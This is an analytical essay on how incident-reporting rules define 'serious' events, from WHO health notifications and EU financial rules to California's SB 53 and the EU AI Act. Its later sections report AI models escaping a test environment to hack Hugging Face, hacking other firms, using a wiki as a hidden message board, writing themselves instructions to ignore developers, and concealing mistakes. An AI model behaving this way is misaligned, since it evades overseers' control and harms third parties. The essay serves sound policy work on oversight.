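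Governments once had to report only three diseases under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries. As *Global Public Health Security* explains, the 2005 revision extended this duty to any event that might become an international public health emergency. Nobody can list all such events in advance, so the revised regulations include a decision procedure, Annex 2.

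An official who learns of an urgent event has 48 hours to assess it and, if it qualifies, the country then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. The official first checks for smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. The country must report even a single case of these. For other events, the official answers four questions:

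- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to at least two of them is yes, the country must notify WHO. Otherwise it need not do so yet, but should reassess the event when it learns more.

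The same test applies to the four named diseases, but the drafters answered its questions in advance. According to the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, a case of any of them "is unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact", which covers two of the four criteria. An official with a smallpox patient therefore doesn't need to discuss whether the case meets the test.

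Officials can disagree about whether an event is serious and still agree that they have to report it, because answering yes to the question about seriousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for notification. A new infection that has so far been mild may need a report if it is likely to spread, while a bad outbreak of a disease that returns every year may not need one if it is unlikely to cross a border or affect trade.

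The regulations fix the named diseases, the questions, the number of yes answers and the deadlines. National officials answer the questions and have to decide what "serious" and "significant" mean, with little more than some examples to help them.

### Finance: numerical limits

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes much further in replacing such words with numbers. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds.

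A firm first asks whether the incident affected a critical service. If it didn't, the incident isn't major. If it did, and someone gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, the incident is major whatever its size. Without such access, it is major if it meets at least two of six criteria.

| Criterion | Met if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | The incident affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparties involved in it; more than 10% of an average day's transactions, by number or value; or clients or counterparties that matter especially to the firm's business or to the market |
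| Duration | It lasts more than 24 hours, or a service supporting a critical function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in two or more EU countries |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses exceed €100,000, or are likely to |
| Data losses | Harm to data hurts the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Reputation | The media report it; different clients complain repeatedly; the firm is likely to miss regulatory requirements; or it is likely to lose clients, with a material effect on its business |

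There are two limits on clients because firms differ in size. If 10 percent were the only limit, a failure affecting 400,000 of a bank's 5 million clients would not meet the criterion. A small firm's failure could affect every client and still not meet it if the only limit were 100,000.

Suppose a bank's payment app is down for three hours in one country. The failure affects 8 percent of the bank's 500,000 clients and 8 percent of a day's transactions, and costs €60,000. The incident meets only the duration criterion, so the bank doesn't have to report it. If a newspaper then runs a story about it, the incident probably meets the reputation criterion too and becomes major, although the harm to clients is the same. Press coverage may be a reasonable sign that an incident matters, but it also depends on what else is in the news that day.

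DORA also requires firms to treat recurring incidents as a single major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. Most firms must check for this every month. Two 70-minute failures of a critical service, for example, are each below the two-hour limit but total 140 minutes. Deciding whether they have the same cause still takes judgment. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea of adding incidents together for a proposed framework for AI incidents, along with the idea of events that always require notification.

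The first year's reports show that numerical limits do not guarantee consistent reporting. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the three European Supervisory Authorities for finance. Most qualified through their duration or the number of clients, counterparties and transactions affected, and about 16 percent met the reputation criterion. The regulators found that practices differed between sectors and countries. One firm applied the criteria differently from others for so long that it inflated the total for its whole sector. Almost 40 percent of reports gave no costs, which may be a mistake, since firms are supposed to include staff time spent handling an incident. Some firms also entered dates in fields meant for amounts of money.

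Almost 60 percent of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. The ESAs suggest this was because firms detected and contained problems quickly. The thresholds may also be low, especially for small firms, since a firm with 5,000 clients passes the 10 percent limit when 501 are affected. The published totals don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of separate failures. DORA combines repeated failures within a firm, but when one failure hits many firms, each firm for which it is major has to report it. Many small banks share the same technology suppliers, so one fault can produce dozens of reports.

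### Embryo testing in the United Kingdom: one condition at a time

UK law uses the word "serious" for embryo testing but gives no list of conditions and no numerical limit. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, clinics may test embryos for an inherited abnormality only if there is a significant risk that a person with the abnormality will have a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, must be satisfied that this risk exists.

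When a clinic wants to test for a condition that the regulator has not yet approved, it applies to the regulator's Statutory Approvals Committee. The committee considers the medical evidence, including the symptoms, the age at which they begin, the available treatments and the chance that someone with the gene variant will become ill. If it approves the condition, the regulator adds it to a public list, and other clinics licensed for this kind of testing can test for it too. Clinicians then discuss with each couple whether testing is appropriate for them, given the couple's view of the condition and their family circumstances.

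Parliament fixed the standard and the procedure, and left the committee to decide which conditions meet the standard. In Kaplow's terms, the law starts as a standard, and each approval adds a rule for one condition. Deciding whether a condition is "serious" takes a lot of work, but the committee has to do it only once for each condition, however many couples later rely on the decision. It can also decide each case without a general definition of seriousness.

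The drawback is that the first couple has to wait for a decision, which may depend on who sits on the committee. The six-year wait of the Japanese applicant with retinoblastoma shows how badly case-by-case approval can go. This approach is also too slow for urgent decisions, since a committee that meets every few weeks could not decide within 48 hours whether to report a new outbreak.

### Measuring agreement

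All four systems rely on people applying words like "serious" or "significant" in roughly the same way. The simplest check is to give two people the same cases and count how often they agree, but two people guessing at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose two assessors each rate the same 100 adverse events:

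| | Second assessor: serious | Second assessor: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: serious** | 20 | 15 |
| **First assessor: not serious** | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 events, so their raw agreement is 0.70. Each calls 35 percent of events serious. If they did so independently of each other and of the facts, both would say "serious" for 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25 percent of events, and both would say "not serious" for 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25 percent. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.545. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the assessors actually achieve:

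κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.34 is low for a decision with legal consequences. If the assessors worked for different companies, each company would report 35 of these events, but they would have only 20 in common.

Kappa also depends on how common serious events are. If both assessors call 5 of 100 events serious and 65 not serious, and each calls 15 serious that the other does not, they still agree on 70 percent of events. But chance alone would now produce 68 percent agreement, so kappa falls to about 0.06. When serious events are rare, assessors can reach high raw agreement mainly by agreeing on the ordinary cases.

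Kappa also doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose the first assessor calls 50 events serious, including all 20 that the second does. Raw agreement is again 70 percent, and kappa is 0.40, a little higher than in the original example. But every disagreement now goes in the same direction, which suggests that the first assessor has a lower threshold, and a clearer definition might fix that. Disagreement in both directions is harder to correct, because it suggests that the assessors see the cases differently.

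### How consistently officials apply Annex 2

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a study of whether national officials interpret Annex 2 in the same way. The researchers invited 193 of the offices responsible for notifying WHO to judge ten invented events, and 142 (74 percent) did so between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the offices answered Annex 2's four questions and decided whether it was notifiable. Seven public health experts judged the same events separately, and the researchers took an answer as the standard if at least five experts gave it.

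Officials mostly agreed when an event was notifiable. For six of the ten events, 76 to 91 percent of offices said that the country should notify WHO. Offices were close to evenly split on the other four, with majorities of 54 to 60 percent. The study did not calculate kappa, but its figures give a rough idea of how often offices would agree on these four. Leaving aside "don't know" answers, if 55 percent of offices say yes and 45 percent say no, two offices picked at random will agree 0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 50 percent of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match.

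The expert panel considered five events notifiable and four not, and could not agree on an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. The typical office correctly classified four of the five notifiable events but only two of the four others, so offices would have missed few notifiable events but raised many false alarms. Haustein and colleagues point out that some of this caution may come from the survey itself, because officials may have thought an unnecessary notification would look better than a missed one.

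Offices disagreed for different reasons. They were divided on whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, and the researchers thought that only a numerical threshold for the increase would produce complete consensus. Most offices thought the emergence of a bacterium resistant to all antibiotics was serious, but they disagreed about whether it was "unusual or unexpected", since antibiotic resistance has been growing for years. Offices disagreed more about the risk of international spread than about seriousness. They split almost evenly over one of the four questions ten times, and five of those splits were about spread.

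The officials also departed from the fixed rule that two yes answers require notification. In all, 64 percent of offices broke it at least once, and it was broken in 15 percent of all assessments. The experts never broke it. Breaking the rule seems to have improved the offices' agreement with the panel. If every office had applied the rule strictly to its own answers, the typical office would have recognised only one of the four non-notifiable events instead of two, with no significant gain in detecting the notifiable ones. Officials apparently answered yes too readily and then used their overall judgment to correct for it. As a result, someone reading the written rule could not predict their decisions.

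Practice may help, since the offices that agreed more closely with the experts tended to be those that used Annex 2 more often. But frequency of use and national income together explained only 15 percent of the variation in agreement. More than two-thirds of respondents had used Annex 2 less than once a month or not at all in the past year.

### Does the procedure identify the right events?

People can agree and still be wrong. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested Annex 2 on 175 real events, such as the appearance of new pathogens and new forms of drug resistance. One investigator applied the four criteria strictly, using only information available at the time. Three experts, who didn't know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international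 concern.

| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Notifiable under Annex 2** | 44 | 80 |
| **Not notifiable** | 2 | 49 |

The procedure caught 44 of the 46 events that mattered, but it also flagged 80 of the 129 that did not. WHO would therefore have received almost two false alarms for each real concern. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable while notifications are few, because missing an international emergency would be much worse than checking a harmless event. If countries began to use the procedure routinely, the burden of false alarms would grow.

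The investigator and the experts gave matching answers on seriousness for only 49.7 percent of events, compared with 81 percent for international spread and 96 percent for travel or trade restrictions. This is weaker evidence that "serious" is too vague a criterion than it appears, because the investigator had to predict how serious an event would be, while the experts knew how it had turned out. The researchers recommend making the criterion more specific, but some of the mismatch would remain even with a precise shared definition, because early reports often contain too little information to predict how bad an outbreak will become. It is also easier to establish afterwards whether a disease crossed a border than whether its effects were serious.

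Neither study shows what governments do when notification could damage their trade or tourism. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Since the offices had recognised most of the notifiable events in the survey, the researchers suspected causes other than failure to recognise events, such as weak disease surveillance and political or economic pressure. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76 percent of the offices that had ever notified WHO said they had based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5 percent of respondents admitted that they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one explained the decision as "maybe fear of its impact".

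### Clinicians grading the same patients

Doctors can examine and question the patient, unlike officials reading a short description, but they still often differ. Atkinson, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of Adverse Symptom Event Reporting by Clinicians*, compared the grades that two clinicians independently gave each of 393 cancer patients at the same visit. The clinicians graded seven symptoms on a standard scale for side effects of cancer treatment, which has a written description of each grade. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (which, like kappa, is 1 when agreement is perfect), ranged from 0.46 for vomiting to 0.71 for nerve damage.

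It is surprising that the clinicians agreed least about vomiting, since episodes can be counted. Patients may have told the two clinicians different things, in which case better descriptions of the grades would not have helped much. The study also concerned severity rather than seriousness, so it doesn't show how often clinicians would disagree about whether to report an event. If both would report to the regulator only events of grade 3 or higher, a disagreement between grades 2 and 3 would affect whether an event is reported, but one between grades 1 and 2 would not.

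## Which AI incidents must be reported

AI laws also mix fixed criteria with terms that need interpretation, but developers have had few occasions to apply them. The best-known came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house. The models got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models exploited vulnerabilities and accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI described it as the most severe activity of this kind by its models so far. The company notified the EU, but California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

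### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
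- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion enter only through the term "catastrophic risk", which also limits how the harm can come about. It must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

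- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

None of these would apply if a bridge collapsed and killed 200 people because engineers had trusted a model's faulty calculation. The law also excludes information people could easily have found elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

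It isn't clear when a catastrophic risk has materialised. The natural reading is that more than 50 people must actually have died or been seriously injured, or the damage must have passed $1 billion. On a looser reading, it is enough for a model to do one of the listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack unsupervised, and cause some harm. The drafters probably didn't mean the looser reading, because it would make the numbers almost irrelevant to reporting.

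On the natural reading, the law sets a much lower reporting threshold for injuries than for property damage. A developer must report a loss of control that breaks one person's finger. If a loss of control destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody, the developer doesn't have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

California's Labor Code contains a second definition of "critical safety incident", which applies to whistleblower protections and doesn't determine what developers must report. It also covers thefts of weights that lead only to property damage, and models below the computing threshold (the text is on FindLaw). Gomez and colleagues quote this definition when they criticise SB 53, so the reporting duty is somewhat narrower than their paper suggests.

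Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which developers and the public can report incidents. A report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section shows that these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have little way of knowing how often developers report incidents.

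### The EU's four kinds of harm

The EU AI Act uses no casualty or damage figures. Under Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, an AI incident or malfunction is a "serious incident" if it causes at least one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
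- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the EU definition, however the AI system contributed to it. An incident in which someone follows a system's bad medical advice and dies would qualify. It would not meet California's definition, because nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model, and only one person died.

Other harms to health and property must be reported if they are "serious". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to clarify the definition, but covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), its factors for judging damage to property include how significant the property is and how permanent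 the damage is. For environmental damage, the guidance refers to existing directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. These factors narrow the possible answers, but a company whose system corrupts a customer's database must still decide for itself how significant the database was.

The Act applies this definition in two places. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including OpenAI, to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but it sets no number of days.

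The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches as well as serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Article 3(49) does not mention security breaches. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, add that non-binding Commission guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

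### New York, Illinois and the overall comparison

New York has adopted California's definition, and Fischer and Presta describe the one in Illinois's SB 315 as essentially the same, so any gap in California's wording now exists in all three states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days. Officials will learn of the same few incidents sooner, but developers won't have to report any others.

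| | Does it count deaths or dollars? | Main terms left to judgment | Must harm have happened? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, for catastrophic risk; any death or bodily injury for stolen weights and loss of control | "Serious injury", "materially", "deceptive techniques" | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
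| New York and Illinois | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No, but one death is enough | "Serious", "irreversible", "infringement" | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Not for security breaches | What counts as a breach or as serious harm | A security breach may be enough | Fixed deadlines |

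### The Hugging Face incident in California

In this incident, the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight. These are two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near the definition's $1 billion threshold. Without an injury, the incident also falls outside the categories for stolen weights and loss of control.

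The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it is harder to decide whether it applies. SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so the exemption may not apply. But a model that gets out of a test environment through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. Even if the models did deceive someone, somebody must judge whether their behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. It arguably did, since the models had just shown they could break into another company.

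Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the incident met the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the incident probably would not have been reportable under their definitions either.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the reports are for. If they are only meant to alert California to disasters, the law worked as intended. However, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. An escape that did little damage is valuable evidence for that purpose, and California will get it too late if it waits for 51 casualties.

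### The same incident in the EU

OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. This doesn't show that OpenAI was required to report it, since a company may report a doubtful case to be safe.

Experts disagree about whether the Act required the report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover it, because the attack caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch's article in support, although it reaches the opposite conclusion about the Hugging Face incident.

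The models' access to private data may be the best argument for a duty to report. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the data was personal, the incident may have infringed obligations that protect that right. The argument is weaker if the data was only unpublished company information. Whether the Act requires a report could therefore depend on which files the models happened to open, which has little to do with how dangerous the escape was, and a very similar incident could go unreported.

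Another difficulty is that the models were still in testing. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It argues that the duties on developers, including incident reporting, may therefore not apply to an unreleased model. California's SB 53 does cover unreleased models, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, but it covers few of the harms. The EU Act covers more of them, though it may miss the models most likely to escape from a test.

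The code of practice fits the incident better, since breaking into another company's systems is a security breach on any ordinary reading. But the code has gaps too. In another incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board, which The Next Web notes doesn't fit cleanly into either of the code's categories.

OpenAI did not report the wiki incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also had not filed a formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May 2026 and, among other things, looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws. Euractiv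 infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That is a reasonable guess, but if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, even a fairly broad interpretation might not cover what the agents did there.

### A stress test with ten incidents

One case can't show how well a set of criteria works in general. Gomez and colleagues tested their framework, which borrows from disease and financial reporting, on ten incidents. They asked when an AI incident calls for an international response, not when a company must report it to a regulator.

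The framework has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order. The assessor first rules out any incident that AI did not help cause or that existing rules exclude, as they often do for military uses. Under the next criterion, an incident goes straight to the top category, even if no harm has followed, when a model helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or a developer lost control.

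For any other incident, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause and, if there are any, assesses them together. The assessor then identifies the type of harm and rates its severity on a scale where level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. The last three criteria are whether containing the incident requires international coordination, whether permanent damage in one country would affect others, and whether a near miss has revealed a fault that affects other systems or countries.

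There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
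| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
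| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well for the sexualised images and the psychological harm, where each case was minor and only the total was alarming. The paper reports that grouping the cases lifted both incidents over the severity threshold, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The decision to escalate them therefore seems to have depended partly on the researchers' overall judgment.

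The loss-of-control category also requires interpretation. The paper lists the coding agent's attack on the maintainer under loss of control but gives it only an alert, even though loss of developer control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation. On a plain reading, the Hugging Face incident, which happened after the analysis, would fall into the top category.

The test is limited as evidence because the researchers selected the incidents and applied their own criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. Unlike the studies of disease reporting, the test had no separate panel to decide the right answers, so its results can't give an error rate.

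The ten cases still help check what the laws cover. From the paper's descriptions, none would clearly have counted as a critical safety incident under California's law. Most involved no reported deaths or injuries, and the deaths that did occur were not caused by someone stealing a frontier model's weights or a developer losing control of a frontier model.

### Triggers that wait for confirmed harm

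Gomez and colleagues' first criticism of the laws is that most of their triggers require harm to have happened already. Stolen model weights are the clearest example. A developer may notice the theft within hours, but if the thieves then use the model to attack a hospital on another continent, the developer may never learn of the attack, and the hospital may never learn which model was used. Neither would then know that the theft led to an injury, which is what would make the incident reportable in California.

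The researchers argue that developers should report before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. Their main precedent is the health regulations' rule on single cases of smallpox.

Smallpox is an unusually easy case, however, because a laboratory can confirm it and everyone agrees it is dangerous. Theft of model weights is nearly as clear, and requiring developers to report every theft would probably produce few reports. "Loss of control" is much less clear, since it could include a model that ignores an instruction and is shut down a minute later. The condition that severe harm be likely also requires a forecast, and experts disagree most about forecasts. A short list of observable events, such as a model getting out of a test environment and onto the internet,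 would avoid much of that disagreement.

Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, the developer is the most likely to see the danger early but has the least reason to report it. Requiring reports only after harm is confirmed makes this worse, because the developer can stay within the law by not looking into what happened next.

### Terms that nobody can measure

The researchers also criticize legal terms that developers can't turn into a test. To apply the EU's category on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. The researchers object to "serious harm to a person's health" because developers have no measurable threshold for "serious".

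The objection about fundamental rights is convincing. A developer's logs may show that a model ranked one job applicant below another, but they won't show whether the ranking was unlawful discrimination, and courts can take years to decide that.

The objection about health is weaker. Drug companies have worked with the word "serious" for decades because regulators tied it to observable outcomes, such as a hospital stay. An AI regulator could do the same. Developers mainly lack the information they would need to apply such a definition. A doctor who suspects a drug reaction may contact the manufacturer, but a doctor treating someone who has talked to a chatbot for months may not know about the conversations.

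Numerical thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they can exclude serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall far below both of California's thresholds, although most people would call it serious. They prefer the approach of the EU's financial rules, which set lower thresholds on several measures at once. Financial firms have applied even those thresholds inconsistently, but an AI developer could check most of them against its own records.

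### Should developers report near misses?

In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief with seven recommendations. The first would require developers to report near misses, and the second would extend reporting to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these two changes would have made the Hugging Face incident reportable regardless of how much damage it caused. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not through mandatory reports.

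The main argument for the proposal is that a near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster, without the victims. At Moltbook, researchers got into the exposed database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 out of 5, but thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had got in first. Other industries already learn from near misses. Aviation rules, for example, require investigations of them and forbid using those investigations to assign blame. A survey of AI rules in April 2026 found no binding framework that required developers to report near misses.

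The main drawback of requiring developers to report possible warning signs is the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that each report costs the company and the agency a total of $10,000 in staff time, and that failing to report a real warning sign causes $10 million of avoidable harm on average. By the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, a developer should report an event whenever the chance that it is a real warning exceeds 10,000 / (10,000 + 10,000,000), or about 0.1 percent. On these figures, reporting would be worthwhile even if 99 out of 100 reports were useless.

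But that calculation assumes someone reads each report. If the agency can review 10 reports a week and receives 100, a real warning has about a one in ten chance of a prompt review. Reporting it then prevents about $1 million of harm on average instead of $10 million, so the break-even chance rises to about 1 percent. A reporting rule can therefore defeat its own purpose if it produces more reports than the agency can review. AI companies already have this problem with alerts from their own automated monitors.

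The number of reports depends on what counts as one incident. In September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had written instructions to itself, including directions to ignore developer messages, into 27 summaries of its own work. OpenAI described this as one incident. A rule that counted every summary would have required 27 reports about the same fault, and a model could misbehave thousands of times during training.

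It would therefore make sense to require a report for each new kind of failure, with an update if it spreads or gets worse. The phrase "could have caused serious harm" also needs limits, since it could be read to cover almost any error. Gomez and colleagues' stricter criterion requires a narrowly averted incident that reveals a fault affecting other systems or countries.

Regulators could also ask for much less information about near misses than about serious incidents, perhaps a single page, and investigate only a few of the near misses. GovAI recommends independent investigations for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. The agency would still have to decide what is serious, but a mistake at that point would matter less because the agency would already have the report and could reopen the case.

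Companies may report less candidly if they expect punishment. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection to encourage early and frank reports. The Commission has already said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape the consequences of its own negligence by reporting it.

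### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its own deadlines for publicly disclosing cases of misalignment, by which it means unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for public disclosure |
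|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company says it favours transparency even when it isn't sure how significant an incident is, so the framework has a much lower threshold than any of the laws.

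In one of its first six disclosures, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. In others, models searched public code for leaked access keys or uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. None of these incidents caused anywhere near 50 casualties. Some are arguably closer to California's deception category than the Hugging Face hack was, since the models were hiding things from the people who trained them. It is debatable whether they showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the voluntary framework doesn't require anyone to decide.

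OpenAI's deadlines compare fairly well with the law. Six business days is at least 8 calendar days, and 12 is at least 16, roughly the same as California's 15. OpenAI's reports are also public, while California's are confidential. The weakness is that incidents that harm outsiders, which other people most need to hear about, are also the most likely to involve third parties and so to fall on the slowest track. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it may also delay details for legal or security reasons.

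Past delays suggest that reporting requirements matter. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Google said the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

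A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices the incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the October before. OpenAI may have found some of them only months after they happened. California's deadline also runs from discovery, so it has the same limitation.

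The company presents the framework as a stopgap and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A voluntary policy binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can change it at any time.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

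The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. By the end of that month, according to Huxiu, it had asked more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for information about systemic risks. No one had yet settled whether the incidents were reportable.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts still disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.

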